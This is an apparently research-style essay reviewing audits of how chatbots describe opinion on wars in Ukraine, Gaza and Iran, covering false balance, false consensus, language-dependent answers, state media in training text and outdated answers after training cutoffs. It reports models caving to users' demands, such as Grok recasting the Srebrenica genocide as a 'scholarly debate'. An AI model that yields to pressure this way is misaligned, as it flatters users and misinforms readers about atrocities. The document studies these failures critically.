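DeepSeek and Grok failed equally often when users demanded balance, but Grok's overall failure rate of 47% was nearly twice DeepSeek's because it failed more often in other kinds of conversations. It failed 60% of those that contained slurs or coded language, for example. The score covers eleven faults, including false balance, so the 47% doesn't measure false balance alone. The rates for conversations in which users demanded balance come closer to measuring it, though those conversations could also fail for other reasons.

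A jump from 3 to 13 failures in 15 conversations is far too large to be due to chance. But 15 conversations are too few to confirm that Claude resists pressure, because a model that fails one of them could have a true failure rate of about 30%.

In the Srebrenica conversation, the user wanted the genocide treated as a matter of scholarly debate. Grok 4 removed the word "genocide" from the title, added "Scholarly Debates", and moved the legal classification to a later section as one perspective among others. The added phrase is worse than the omission, which need not misinform anyone, because "Scholarly Debates" is a claim about how opinion is divided, and Grok took that claim from the user.

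Models' average scores were worst on Israel-Palestine (5.04) and Russia-Ukraine (4.98), and among the best on Rwanda and its neighbours. Kryshtal suggests that models learn about older conflicts from tribunal records and scholarship, and about current ones from news with competing partisan framings. The gap may also exist because courts have ruled on Rwanda while many questions about Gaza remain undecided, so an answer about Gaza that gives both sides may be accurate. Scores of 5 and 6 cover answers that default to "both sides", and the judge had to decide each time whether responsibility was clear enough to make this a fault.

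The judge was also a model from one of the companies under test. Simple favouritism can't explain the ranking, because a model from a different company, OpenAI, had the lowest failure rate. The judge gave largely the same results in five runs, which shows only that it was consistent. All the conversations were in English, and the companies have since released newer models.

### Seven questions about Ukraine

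Samokhodskyi describes the method of his Policy Genome study, published in January 2026, in *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*. He asked six chatbots seven questions about Russian disinformation, such as the claim that Ukraine staged the massacre of civilians in Bucha. The chatbots were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Alice, which is made by the Russian company Yandex. He put each question to them in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and did not try to establish why they answered as they did.

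Samokhodskyi reports that the four Western chatbots answered 86% to 95% of questions correctly and never endorsed propaganda outright. He found what he calls "bothsidesism" in 5% to 19% of cases.

If each chatbot answered each of the seven questions once in each of the three languages, it gave 21 answers, so 86% is 18 correct answers and 95% is 20. Each of the four Western chatbots gave between one and four answers with "bothsidesism", for a total of between seven and thirteen out of 84. These are enough to show that the problem exists but too few to rank the chatbots.

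Some answers also count toward both sets of percentages. A chatbot with at least 18 correct answers has at most three that were not correct, so the one with four "bothsides" answers must have given at least one that also counted as correct. Samokhodskyi apparently used the "bothsides" label for how an answer was framed, and an answer framed that way can still be factually accurate.

His published examples of false balance all come from one question, "Who provoked the conflict in Ukraine?" *Russia's war in Ukraine*, a Euronews report by Nilsson-Julien, attributes the reply about perspective to Grok, which added that any discussion should rest on verifiable facts. Each chatbot answered this question in three languages, which makes up three of its 21 answers, or 14%, so the question could account for most of even the highest rate of false balance.

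It is really several questions:

- Which country sent its army into the other in February 2022? Russia did, and its president announced it.
- Had Ukraine or NATO done anything that gave Russia a legal right to attack? Few governments have said so.
- Why did Russia's leaders decide to invade? Scholars disagree about this.

"It depends on one's perspective" is a bad answer to the first question, a misleading answer to the second and a fair answer to the third. The verb "provoked" suggests the third question, because people usually ask who provoked an attack when they already know who carried it out. Samokhodskyi could reply that Russian officials use the word to shift blame, and that a chatbot that accepts it without question helps them. To find out which question a chatbot got wrong, an auditor would have to ask all three separately.

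In a larger test, *What does AI think about Ukraine?*, the Ukrainian data-journalism outlet Texty and its partner OpenBabylon gave 27 freely downloadable models 2,803 questions. Each question had four possible answers, labelled pro-Ukrainian, Western neutrality, Russian propaganda, and ignorant or dismissive. The models chose "Western neutrality" most often, including in 52.1% of answers on anti-corruption policy. But the "neutral" answer to a question about Ukraine's national identity was that internal divisions and outside pressure had called its integrity into question, which is a disputable claim. The models also had to choose one answer, so they could not report how opinion was divided among the four positions.

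*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit, measured something closer to false balance. In April 2025 researchers collected 416 answers from four chatbots to prompts based on Russian disinformation, and 5% of the answers supported the false claim. Another 30 answers cited a network of pro-Kremlin websites without supporting the false claim. About ten of these, roughly 2% of all answers, presented the network's claims as part of "conflicting reports". The prompts concerned factual claims, such as stories about biological laboratories, so the figure may not apply to questions about whether a war is lawful.

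### Evidence that models overstate agreement

No published audit appears to have tested whether models overstate agreement about a war. The best evidence that they might do so comes from how they handle science.

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee examined 4,900 summaries written by ten models. The models often dropped the limits researchers had put on their findings. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones. If a model did the same with the March 2022 resolution on Ukraine, "141 states deplored the invasion" could become "the international community deplored the invasion".

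*Generics in science communication* (2026) examined sentences such as "exercise improves memory", which generalise without specifying how many people they apply to. Models rated these sentences and other scientific conclusions higher than laypeople and experts did. ChatGPT-5 preferred such sentences for reporting science, while the human respondents clearly did not. "International lawyers consider the strikes unlawful" has the same form, and a reader could take it to mean 60% of lawyers or 99%. The study suggests that training models to trust scientific sources may be partly responsible, a cause that would not obviously apply to accounts of war.

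The false consensus effect is people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their choices. *People will agree what I think* (2024) found the same effect in models, using a standard psychology experiment. The effect was largest when the prompt supplied supporting information and asked for no reasoning, and smallest when the prompt supplied opposing information and asked for reasoning in several steps. A model that has just called an attack unlawful might therefore overestimate how many governments agree, but the experiment did not ask about war, and the models it tested are now old.

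Pressure from a user can also make a model assert agreement more often. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested how three models responded to users sceptical of established science. None responded with false balance. A Llama model's use of language asserting a consensus nearly tripled, from 0.066 to 0.185 on the study's measure, while a Mistral model's answers barely changed. The study measured wording, not whether Llama overstated how far scientists agreed. But a model that responds this way when a user doubts that lawyers agree about Gaza could easily produce false consensus.

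The evidence from models' actual answers about war is mostly anecdotal. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative and strongly pro-Israel American outlet, complained about chatbots' answers on Gaza in *'Reliable' Al Jazeera Is Top Source*. The article quoted Gemini as writing that there was "a strong international consensus among humanitarian organizations and UN bodies" that Israel's actions had directly caused the famine there. Gemini added that Israel rejected this and blamed Hamas.

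That sentence is better than the complaint suggests, because it names the groups that supposedly agree. A UN-backed monitoring system confirmed famine in part of Gaza in August 2025 and called it entirely man-made. Days later, every member of the Security Council except the United States also called it a man-made crisis. These statements are strong evidence of agreement that people caused the famine, but weaker evidence of agreement that Israel's actions alone did. The word "international" could also make readers think Gemini meant governments.

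The Free Beacon's stronger complaint was that the only counterarguments in ChatGPT's answer on genocide were the Israeli government's denials. Some scholars who do not work for Israel also reject the charge, so leaving them out makes the disagreement look like one between experts and the accused. But the article quotes only parts of the answers and does not say how many times the outlet asked each question, so it can't show how common the fault is.

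*Introducing NewsBench*, a product announcement by the chatbot evaluation company Forum AI, reports a similar overstatement about Iran. Grok said American assessments had found that Iran had no effective navy, air force or advanced air defences left, but public reporting described those forces as degraded.

### Making models vote on Gaza

Some websites make models answer yes or no and present the results as a poll. Opper, a software company, has published two such polls, which are vendor demonstrations rather than research. *Is Israel committing genocide in Gaza?* put its title question to six models. *Is Israel's war against Palestine a genocide?* put its title question to four models, including newer versions from the same companies.

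| Developer | "Is Israel committing genocide in Gaza?" | "Is Israel's war against Palestine a genocide?" |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes (GPT-5.4) | Yes (GPT-5.5) |
| Anthropic | Yes (Claude Opus 4.6) | No (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Google | No (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | No (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| xAI | No (Grok 4.1 Fast) | No (Grok 4.3) |
| Perplexity | Yes (Sonar Pro) | Not asked |
| Moonshot AI | No (Kimi K2.5) | Not asked |

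The first poll was a tie, but Opper gave it the heading "Majority — No". The summary on the same page described the result as a deadlock that reflected an intense global divide over the conflict. The poll covered six models from companies in two countries, so it did not measure world opinion, and even a unanimous vote would not have shown that courts, governments or scholars agreed.

Claude's change from yes to no is weak evidence that Anthropic changed its model's opinion, because the question also changed and each version answered only once. Their explanations also applied different standards. Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that the evidence of intent supported the charge, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 wrote that it chose "no" to reflect the lack of a formal legal determination. Someone could accept both explanations without contradiction. Gemini 3.1 Pro called its vote a "technical placeholder",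 so counting it as a judgement that Israel was not committing genocide would be a mistake.

Having to vote may also make a model's account of opinion more one-sided. Sonar Pro, which voted yes, referred to a "convergence" of assessments by UN bodies, human rights organisations and scholars, without mentioning the scholars who disagree. Kimi K2.5, which voted no, wrote that international bodies had not definitively established genocidal intent, without mentioning the UN commission that had found it. Both omissions made opinion look more favourable to the model's own vote. This is consistent with the format leading models to argue for their vote, but two answers are weak evidence.

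The more useful finding is that four of the ten answers misread the International Court of Justice's January 2024 order, much as NPR did. They said the Court had found a plausible risk of genocide, or plausible genocide, when it had found plausible rights. Two of those models voted yes and two voted no, so a model can make this mistake whichever conclusion it reaches. Anyone can check the error against the order without deciding whether Israel is committing genocide.

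### Why models might make these errors

**Sycophancy**, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, fits Kryshtal's pressure results well. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model he tested, deteriorated most sharply, and he describes it as famously sycophantic. Forum AI similarly found that ChatGPT changed its view of American voter ID laws to match the prompt, whether the prompt said the laws protect democracy or threaten it.

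However, the three models in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* did not give way to sceptical users. The results may differ because at least some of Kryshtal's users gave the model a task, such as rewriting a summary. A model might make a change when instructed to, even if it would not make the same change in response to an argument. If sycophancy is the cause, a user who insists that "everyone agrees" should get false consensus from the same model that gives another user false balance. Kryshtal tested only the effect of pressure towards balance.

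Training models to be neutral could explain why they produce false balance without being asked for balance. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic has trained Claude to avoid swaying users on high-stakes political questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had to stay neutral on complex issues without a "universally accepted consensus", a standard almost no war would meet. But a model's description of its own rules is weak evidence of how its developer trained it. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking also resisted demands for balance better than any other configuration, although Anthropic trains for even-handedness. Neutrality training also does not explain false consensus.

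One-sided source text could explain both errors, since a model may repeat sweeping phrases about "the world" or copy the structure of articles that quote both governments. Chatbots that search the web can also pick up new material from one side. *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), found that almost a fifth of chatbots' answers on Ukraine cited sources linked to the Russian state. In Forum AI's tests, 35% of answers on foreign policy cited at least one state-controlled outlet.

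Citations don't show how the sources affected an answer, because a chatbot may cite a Russian outlet only to report what Russia claims. The Free Beacon's evidence that chatbots rely on Al Jazeera is weaker still, because it comes from asking the chatbots which outlets they had used most in the past month. A chatbot normally has no record of its conversations with other users and may invent a list.

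*LLMs grooming or data voids?* traced most citations of pro-Kremlin sites to prompts about obscure details that reputable outlets had not covered. That gap in coverage can explain why a model repeats a rumour about a laboratory, but not why it gives a "both sides" answer about who attacked Ukraine, which reputable outlets have covered exhaustively. Kryshtal also argues against source text as the main cause, on the grounds that models trained on broadly similar text had very different failure rates. The argument is reasonable, but the companies publish too little about their training text for anyone to know how similar it is.

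A better way to test for learned associations is to change only the names. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) gave seven openly available models 5,600 pairs of prompts about imaginary violations of international law. The prompts in each pair differed only in which country was the attacker and which was the victim. A judge model then scored, from 0 to 15, how differently the two answers treated the countries.

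All seven models were less even-handed with countries in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, than with fictional countries or pairs such as France and Germany. The gap ranged from 0.50 to 2.11 points. Some of the difference arose because a model refused to answer, or rejected the scenario as false, for only one of the two countries. So what a model has learned about real countries affects its legal analysis. The experiment does not show whether it learned this from its original training text or from later training.

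The format of the question probably explains much of the confusion over Gaza, where "no" meant "not genocide" in some answers and "not yet decided by a court" in others. It may also explain some of Policy Genome's results, since "provoked" can be read in several ways. Emotional wording may matter too. Stray and colleagues took questions about American politics from Reddit and found that people approved less of models' answers to politically charged questions than of their answers to neutral ones, though the charged questions may have been harder to answer well.

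Of the four explanations, compliance with the user has the best support as a cause of false balance under pressure, though Kryshtal says his data can't separate the possible causes. Overgeneralising from source text is the most plausible explanation for false consensus, but the evidence for it comes only from how models handle science.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A researcher could start with an invented war in which Estrygon, one of the fictional countries in the *Poli-Bias* test, invades its neighbour Barataria. Because the war is invented, the model can't be repeating what it read about it in training. The researcher gives the model a short file of documents, including a UN resolution deploring the invasion, passed by 141 votes to 5 with 35 abstentions. The researcher then asks how governments have reacted, changing one thing at a time.

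| Possible cause | What the researcher changes | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The user pushes for "both sides", pushes for "everyone agrees", or does not push | The error follows the direction of the push |
| Neutrality training | The same model before and after the training that makes it even-handed | False balance appears or grows after that training, even when nobody pushes |
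| One-sided source text | The documents quote mostly one side or the other, while the vote stays the same | The description of opinion shifts with the quotations |
| Question format | The user asks for a yes or no, a paragraph, or the number of governments on each side | The error shrinks or disappears when the user asks for numbers |

Repeating the test with the same vote, but with Russia and Ukraine in place of the invented countries, would show how the real names affect the answer. If a model describes the vote fairly for Estrygon but not for Russia, it must have learned something about Russia that affects the answer. A researcher could find out at what stage of training it learned this by comparing the model before and after its later training, but only if the developer releases both versions.

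*Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) offers a partial template for the test of source text. Its method gives a model documents balanced between the two sides, then tells it to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally. Some settings omit this instruction so that its effect can be measured separately. Measuring that effect would be essential in a test about a war, because telling a model to weigh both sides equally when governments have voted 141 to 5 could itself produce false balance.

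The researcher would also need more conversations than Kryshtal's 15 per condition, which are enough to detect a jump from 20% to 87%. Reliably detecting a rise from 20% to 35% would take about 140 per condition.

### The comparison nobody has made

No study appears to have measured how models' answers about a war portray opinion and compared that with recorded opinion. Kryshtal scored sensitivity to a conflict, and Samokhodskyi compared answers with facts he regarded as established. Opper counted verdicts, and Abboud and colleagues measured whether a model treated two countries alike.

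A study could show people Grok's reply about who provoked the conflict in Ukraine, then ask them how many governments had voted to deplore the invasion. The correct number is 141. If these readers guessed about 100 on average and a control group who read nothing guessed closer to 141, the reply would have made the governments look less united than they were. If both groups guessed about 100, the error would come from what people already believed. Koehler ran a similar study on economists' opinions, but his participants read comments by experts, not answers from a model.

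The closest work with models is in physics. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) used models to work out from published papers what physicists agree on about high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. It found that the consensus differed between families of materials and changed over time, and that the researchers themselves could not fully agree on how to weigh the evidence. Recorded votes give researchers a firmer starting point for governments' views on a war than these physicists had, but nobody has yet used these votes to test whether models more often make governments look too divided or too united.

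## Whether the language of the question changes the answer

In March 2022, 141 states voted to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine. That count does not depend on the language of the question, so a model should describe world opinion the same way in Ukrainian, Russian and Swahili. Researchers have found that changing the language of a question can change a model's judgement of a war and the death tolls it gives. They do not appear to have checked whether it also changes how many governments the model says are on each side.

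### Twenty statements in 112 languages

The broadest study is Chupilkin's comparison of models' answers with public opinion and UN votes. In September 2026 he gave GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash twenty statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. Each model rated its agreement with each statement ten times in each language, for a total of 67,200 responses.

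The statements form ten pairs, each with one pro-Russian and one pro-Ukrainian statement. In one pair, the first statement is that Russia was justified in using force to keep Ukraine out of NATO, and the second is that Ukraine was justified in seeking to join. A language's **balance score** is the models' average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus their average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones. It ranges from −100 to 100. Averages of 20 and 70, for example, would give a balance score of −50.

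The models had a negative balance in every language they answered in, which means they leaned towards Ukraine. The scores ranged from −70.49 in Ukrainian to −27.31 in Sango, an official language of the Central African Republic. Swedish scored −53.87, Russian −44.97 and Mandarin in simplified characters −42.72.

Most of the 25.5-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian comes from how strongly the models sided with Ukraine when the question was in Ukrainian. When Chupilkin gave each country a score based on its official languages, the average was −47.92. Russian is only three points from that average, while Ukrainian is nearly 23 points from it. The gap is therefore weak evidence that Russian propaganda pulled the Russian answers away from the rest.

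Sango's score is hard to interpret. Models have probably been trained on very little Sango text, and a model that processes the language poorly may give both sides a middling score, which moves the balance towards zero. A bad translation could have the same effect, and Chupilkin relied on automatic checks of the translations. He notes that the Central African Republic, whose score leaned least towards Ukraine, has military ties with Russia. But if that score averages Sango and French, the country's two official languages, French must have scored about −49, close to the average, and the country would stand out only because of Sango.

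Chupilkin compared the countries' scores with three measures of their attitudes to the war. In the table, a correlation of 0 means two measures have no straight-line relationship, and 1 or −1 means one predicts the other perfectly. The last column is the square of the correlation.

| Measure | Countries | Correlation with balance | Share of variation it accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the public with a favourable view of Russia | 35 | 0.569 | 32% |
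| Non-support for Ukraine in UN votes | 183 | 0.384 | 15% |
| Aid to Ukraine relative to GDP | 41 | −0.707 | 50% |

The second measure averages six General Assembly votes from 2022 and 2023, counting a vote in favour as 0, an abstention as 0.5 and a vote against as 1. All three relationships appeared in each model and remained when any one pair of statements was removed.

These results are only correlations. Poland and Latvia are close to Russia, distrust it and give Ukraine a lot of aid, and their newspapers cover the war from that point of view. A model could learn the same leaning from news, ordinary people's posts or government statements. Chupilkin suggests information warfare as a possible explanation but did not trace any narrative through the models' training text.

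The study also measured the models' own agreement with twenty statements, which is closer to a verdict than to a description of opinion. None of the statements was about how many governments or people held a view, so a model could have a balance of −70 in Ukrainian and −45 in Russian and still report 141 votes in both languages.

The statements also mix different kinds of question. Russia's main motive for invading is a disputed matter of fact, whether recognised borders support Ukraine's claim to Crimea is largely a legal question, and whether sanctions are justified is a matter of opinion. Some paired statements are also compatible. Someone might hold both NATO's expansion and Russia's expansionism substantially responsible for the war, and full agreement with both statements would give a balance of zero. A single score can't show whether a change of language changed the models' answers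 on fact, law or opinion.

### Death tolls and a manifesto

In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) tested GPT-3.5 on death tolls, which researchers can compare with a record. They randomly chose 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from a conflict database. They then asked the model how many people each strike had killed, putting the question 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the group under attack.

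The model's death tolls averaged 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. (University of Zurich's *User Language Distorts ChatGPT Information on Armed Conflicts* gives the first result as 34% *higher* in Arabic, but a toll that is 34% lower in Hebrew is 52% higher in Arabic.) In the attacker's language, the model was also more likely to deny that the strike had happened or to describe another event. Some Turkish answers about strikes on Kurdish targets described 13 Turks who had died in a cave, apparently captives whom Kurdish militants killed in 2021.

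The researchers checked GPT-3.5's death tolls against Arabic news reports and found them too high in both Hebrew and Arabic. They think the model confused these strikes with deadlier and more famous ones. The Hebrew tolls were lower because they were closer to the reported figures, not because they left out deaths that the Arabic answers included. Averaging the two languages would not have corrected the error.

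One result comes close to showing how GPT-3.5 describes opinion. When it was asked what had happened in each strike, its Arabic answers were about 11 times as likely as its Hebrew ones to mention condemnation by the international community. The Arabic answers might have presented a false consensus, the Hebrew answers might have left out real condemnation, or both. Only a record of who condemned which strike could show which explanation is right. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and although GPT-4 showed the same pattern in a smaller check, neither result shows how models behave in 2026.

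A model can also get the facts right in both languages and still evaluate them differently. In *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026) had ChatGPT 5.2 analyse a 2019 statement in which Ukrainian civil society groups set "red lines" for their new president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The Russian and Ukrainian analyses gave the same date, the same kinds of signatories and the same 73% vote share for Zelensky. But in Russian, ChatGPT called the signatories a "quasi-elite" and treated the statement as an attempt to limit an elected government's sovereignty. In Ukrainian, it called them a professional civic elite and described the statement as a normal check on power.

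Smirnov concludes that the language of the prompt alone can change ChatGPT's answer. His experiment doesn't establish this, because he held only one conversation in each language and, as he acknowledges, ChatGPT can give different answers to the same question in the same language.

Chupilkin repeated the questions many times, as did Steinert and Kazenwadel, so their results are much better evidence that changing the prompt changed the answers. They are weaker evidence that language itself was responsible, since a translation can also change a statement's emphasis. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions against treating the differences it found between languages as a pure causal effect of language, partly because the form of the questionnaire also matters.

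### State media in the training text

The best evidence about why answers differ between languages concerns China's government rather than a war. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a public collection of training text for passages the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. They found close matches in 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, and in up to 24% of those that mentioned particular leaders or institutions.

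They then trained copies of Llama 2, an open model, on different kinds of additional Chinese text: news that the government had scripted, other state-controlled news on similar topics, and ordinary web pages. A copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The other texts had weaker effects. Because the copies differed only in their extra training text, the experiment shows that scripted news can cause a model's answers to shift. It doesn't show how much such text has shifted the answers of ChatGPT or Claude.

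The evidence for commercial models is less direct. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On subjects other than China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time, as they would by chance. State media could explain the difference, but so could Chinese text that is friendlier to China independently of the state.

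Waight and colleagues also compared 37 countries and found that, where the press was less free, models tended to favour the government more in the country's own language. This is only a correlation, and the comparison excluded Russian and Arabic because it was limited to languages with at least 70% of their speakers in one country.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for more languages. State media supplied 7.8% of the Belarusian web pages in a large collection of training text, 5.3% of the Arabic, 1.0% of the Russian and 0.2% of the Chinese. The paper counts independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media.

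The last figure is lower than the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found, but Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites. Waight and colleagues also counted copies elsewhere, and only 12% of their matches came from a known government or news site, which reduces the 1.64% to about 0.2%. The close agreement may be partly luck, because the two teams used different collections, but it suggests that the Russian figure could also be a large undercount.

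State media can affect an answer through web search as well. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media to consult, the models' answers about territorial disputes moved towards that country's claims. This is also evidence that state media caused the shift. The effect was strongest with articles in English, which governments publish for foreign readers, so asking in English does not prevent it.

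Training a model for a particular community doesn't reliably give it that community's views. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested four open models built on the same base, using ten contested claims about Ukraine. When they asked in Russian, a model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least, and one adapted for Russian users rejected it most firmly.

### A fault or a service?

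Samokhodskyi regards differences between a model's answers in different languages as a security risk. A model may seem trustworthy in English while its Russian answers repeat propaganda, and an auditor who tests it only in English will miss this.

The opposing view is that a model should adapt to its readers. Smirnov raises this possibility without endorsing it, noting that a Russian speaker might find the vocabulary of Western liberal democracy loaded, and a Ukrainian speaker might find the Russian alternative offensive. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) found that the same model judged political figures differently across the UN's six official languages, and it raises concerns about efforts to make models ideologically "unbiased". If there is no neutral standpoint, giving everyone the views that prevail in English is also a political choice. Liu and colleagues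 found that asking in a country's language usually brought answers closer to public opinion there, which on this view is an improvement.

However, a language is a poor guide to its speaker's opinions. Many Ukrainians grew up speaking Russian, and some of them have fought against the invasion. The text available in a language may also reflect what a government allows people to publish, so a model that reproduces it may repeat the censor's views more than the speakers'. The work of Waight and colleagues makes this a practical concern for Chinese. The defence is stronger where the press is free and most of a language's speakers live in one country.

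Adapting an answer to the language of the question is defensible only on matters of value. People can reasonably disagree about whether sanctions on Russia are worth their cost, and a model might discuss them in terms familiar to its readers. But if the model says in Ukrainian that 141 states deplored the invasion, and in Russian that "about half" did, the Russian answer is false regardless of what Russian speakers value.

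The same goes for local opinion. If a survey finds that most Russians support the war, that is as true in Ukrainian as in Russian. A user who wants to know what Russians think can ask, and the model can label the answer as Russian opinion. The model can also choose details to suit its readers, such as mentioning in a Hindi answer that India abstained, as long as the vote totals stay the same.

The UN Charter is one treaty with equally authentic texts in Chinese, French, Russian, English and Spanish, so the law can't depend on which text a user reads. Lawyers in Moscow and London may still interpret the Charter differently, but a model should report the same interpretations in Russian and English.

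### Asking for the same tally

A researcher could test this by asking for the same vote counts in many languages, using Steinert and Kazenwadel's method of repeating numerical questions. Numbers are easy to compare across languages, and these can be checked against the UN's record. The test could use twelve languages and six General Assembly votes: two on Ukraine, two on Gaza and two on subjects unrelated to any war. Asking three models each question 50 times in each language, in a new conversation each time, would produce 10,800 answers, about a sixth of Chupilkin's total. Web search should be off at first, so that the test measures what the models have learned.

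The unrelated votes help to separate a slant from simple ignorance. The table shows invented average answers for three languages.

| Language | Ukraine, March 2022 (141 in favour) | Gaza, December 2024 (158 in favour) | Unrelated vote (150 in favour) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 141 | 158 | 150 | No error |
| B | 112 | 157 | 149 | A slant on Ukraine |
| C | 104 | 109 | 107 | Poor knowledge of the language or the votes |

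A model might also reproduce a famous vote count correctly in every language but write "the world is divided" in only some of them. To test for this, the researcher could give the model the official count, ask in each language for a paragraph without numbers on how governments reacted, and have professional translators translate all the paragraphs into one language. Readers who did not know which language each paragraph came from could then guess the vote from it, as in the test suggested for Grok's reply about who provoked the war.

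The questions need careful translation. The UN publishes its resolutions in six languages, so questions that quote them can use the official wording in those languages, but a fluent speaker should check the rest. Small differences can matter, as in Article 51, where the English text has "armed attack" and the French has *agression armée*. The researcher could also ask some questions in English and request the answer in Ukrainian, and do the reverse with others. That would show whether an error depends on the language the user writes in or the one the model answers in.

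## Live conflicts, training cutoffs and answers that go out of date

In May 2026 a model's answer that the International Court of Justice (ICJ) had not decided whether Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya would have been correct. By December the same answer would have been false, because the Court ruled in November. A model's training text stops at its cutoff, but people often use the model long afterwards, and without web search its answers can't take account of such a change.

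During a war, four things can change separately:

- the facts, or what investigators know about them
- the legal rulings
- governments' positions
- scholars' views

The United States changed how it voted on Ukraine although the facts of the invasion had not changed, and a scholar can change her mind without a court ruling. A model therefore needs to update one sentence of its answer without assuming that the rest is out of date too.

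New evidence can show that an earlier answer was wrong from the start, for example about whose rocket hit a building, whereas a new ruling or vote usually leaves the earlier answer correct as of its date.

### The months before the cutoff

People write about a war for years after it starts. Training text collected in December 2025 would contain books, judgments and anniversary articles about the invasion of Ukraine, but only the first reports of a battle fought that November. A model's knowledge of the last few months before its training cutoff is therefore limited, even if its developer collected text right up to that date.

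A model's stated training cutoff can also be misleading. In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng and colleagues compared models with successive versions of Wikipedia pages and found that the models often matched versions older than their stated cutoffs suggested. One reason was that new collections of web pages contain many old pages.

Early reports also tend to outnumber corrections. If, for example, 1,000 web pages repeated a mistaken claim about an air strike in the first week and 100 pages corrected it over the next two months, training data that included all of them would contain the mistake ten times as often as the correction. Many news sites republish agency reports, and correcting the original does not correct every copy. Developers remove many duplicates, but rewritten versions can remain. Training also doesn't automatically give later text more weight, and many passages have no clear date.

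Legal commentary can go out of date just as quickly. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and several international lawyers published analyses within days. According to Xu (2025), in *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain*, Israel did not write to the UN Security Council about its legal case until 17 June, and the United States, which bombed Iranian nuclear sites on 21–22 June, wrote on 27 June. The first analysts had to guess which arguments Israel would make. A model trained mostly on their analyses might produce the claim that Israel had given the Council no legal explanation, which was true only until 17 June.

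### Two attacks on Iran

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Israel called its first operation Rising Lion and its second Roaring Lion, and the names are easy to confuse. But the legal arguments for the second attack were weaker, and some lawyers who had been open to a self-defence argument in June rejected it in February.

Opinion on the attack varied widely in June 2025. Within hours, Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law, called it almost certainly illegal. An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, called it "fully justified". Cohen and Shany took a position between these. They defended the operation as part of an existing war, but in Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (2025) they agreed with Milanovic that a state may not attack merely to prevent a distant threat.

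Michael Schmitt rejected the idea that an existing war removed the need to justify a major escalation, but he thought Israel might have a case for anticipatory self-defence, meaning force used to stop an attack before it begins. In Articles of War's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025), he called the claim that the operation was lawful "colorable, but not incontestable", meaning that a lawyer can reasonably argue it, though it may fail.

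Lawyers did disagree about the June attack, but Shany and Cohen recalled in their 2026 Just Security article that most international lawyers had responded to it very negatively. Describing lawyers as evenly divided would therefore have been false balance even then.

Traditionally, lawyers who accepted anticipatory self-defence allowed it only immediately before the other side attacked. Schmitt's test instead depends on whether the enemy intends to attack and is able to, and whether the defender is about to lose its last chance to protect itself. He conceded in Articles of War's *Interpreting the Law of Self-Defense* (2025) that this reinterprets the older rule.

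In Just Security's *Expert Q&A* of 21 February 2026, a week before the second attack, Schmitt, Tess Bridgeman and Ryan Goodman examined whether new strikes would be lawful. The table compares their reasoning with Schmitt's in June.

| Condition | June 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to attack | Iran's leaders had repeatedly called for Israel's destruction. | Iran had expressed no intent to launch a nuclear attack on the United States. |
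| Ability to attack | Iran had no nuclear weapon, but inspectors could not rule out that it was building one. | Iran still had no nuclear weapon, and the June strikes had damaged its programme. |
| Last chance to act | Iran might soon have hidden a weapon underground, although talks were due two days later. | Israel and the United States had shown they could strike again at little risk, and talks were under way. |

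The three concluded that Israel could not make even a "colorable argument" that it had to act at once. The facts had changed, mainly because of the June attack's effect on Iran's nuclear programme, and Schmitt had not adopted a stricter test.

They were writing about a possible attack, so new evidence could have appeared in the final week before it. The evidence that became public suggested there was less reason to attack. Middle East Eye reported that Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, said the day before the attack that Iran had agreed never to have material for a bomb.

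Dissent had narrowed but not disappeared, and some lawyers did not change their minds. Milanovic rejected the second attack as he had the first. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) still defended it and disputed the critics' focus on whether an Iranian attack had been imminent.

### Carrying an old disagreement forward

Suppose a model's training text ends in December 2025. In March 2026 a user pastes in a news report of the new strikes and asks what international lawyers think. The training text covers the June debate. To give a made-up example, the model might reply, "International lawyers are divided. Some say that no attack was imminent, while others see the strikes as anticipatory self-defence or part of an existing war."

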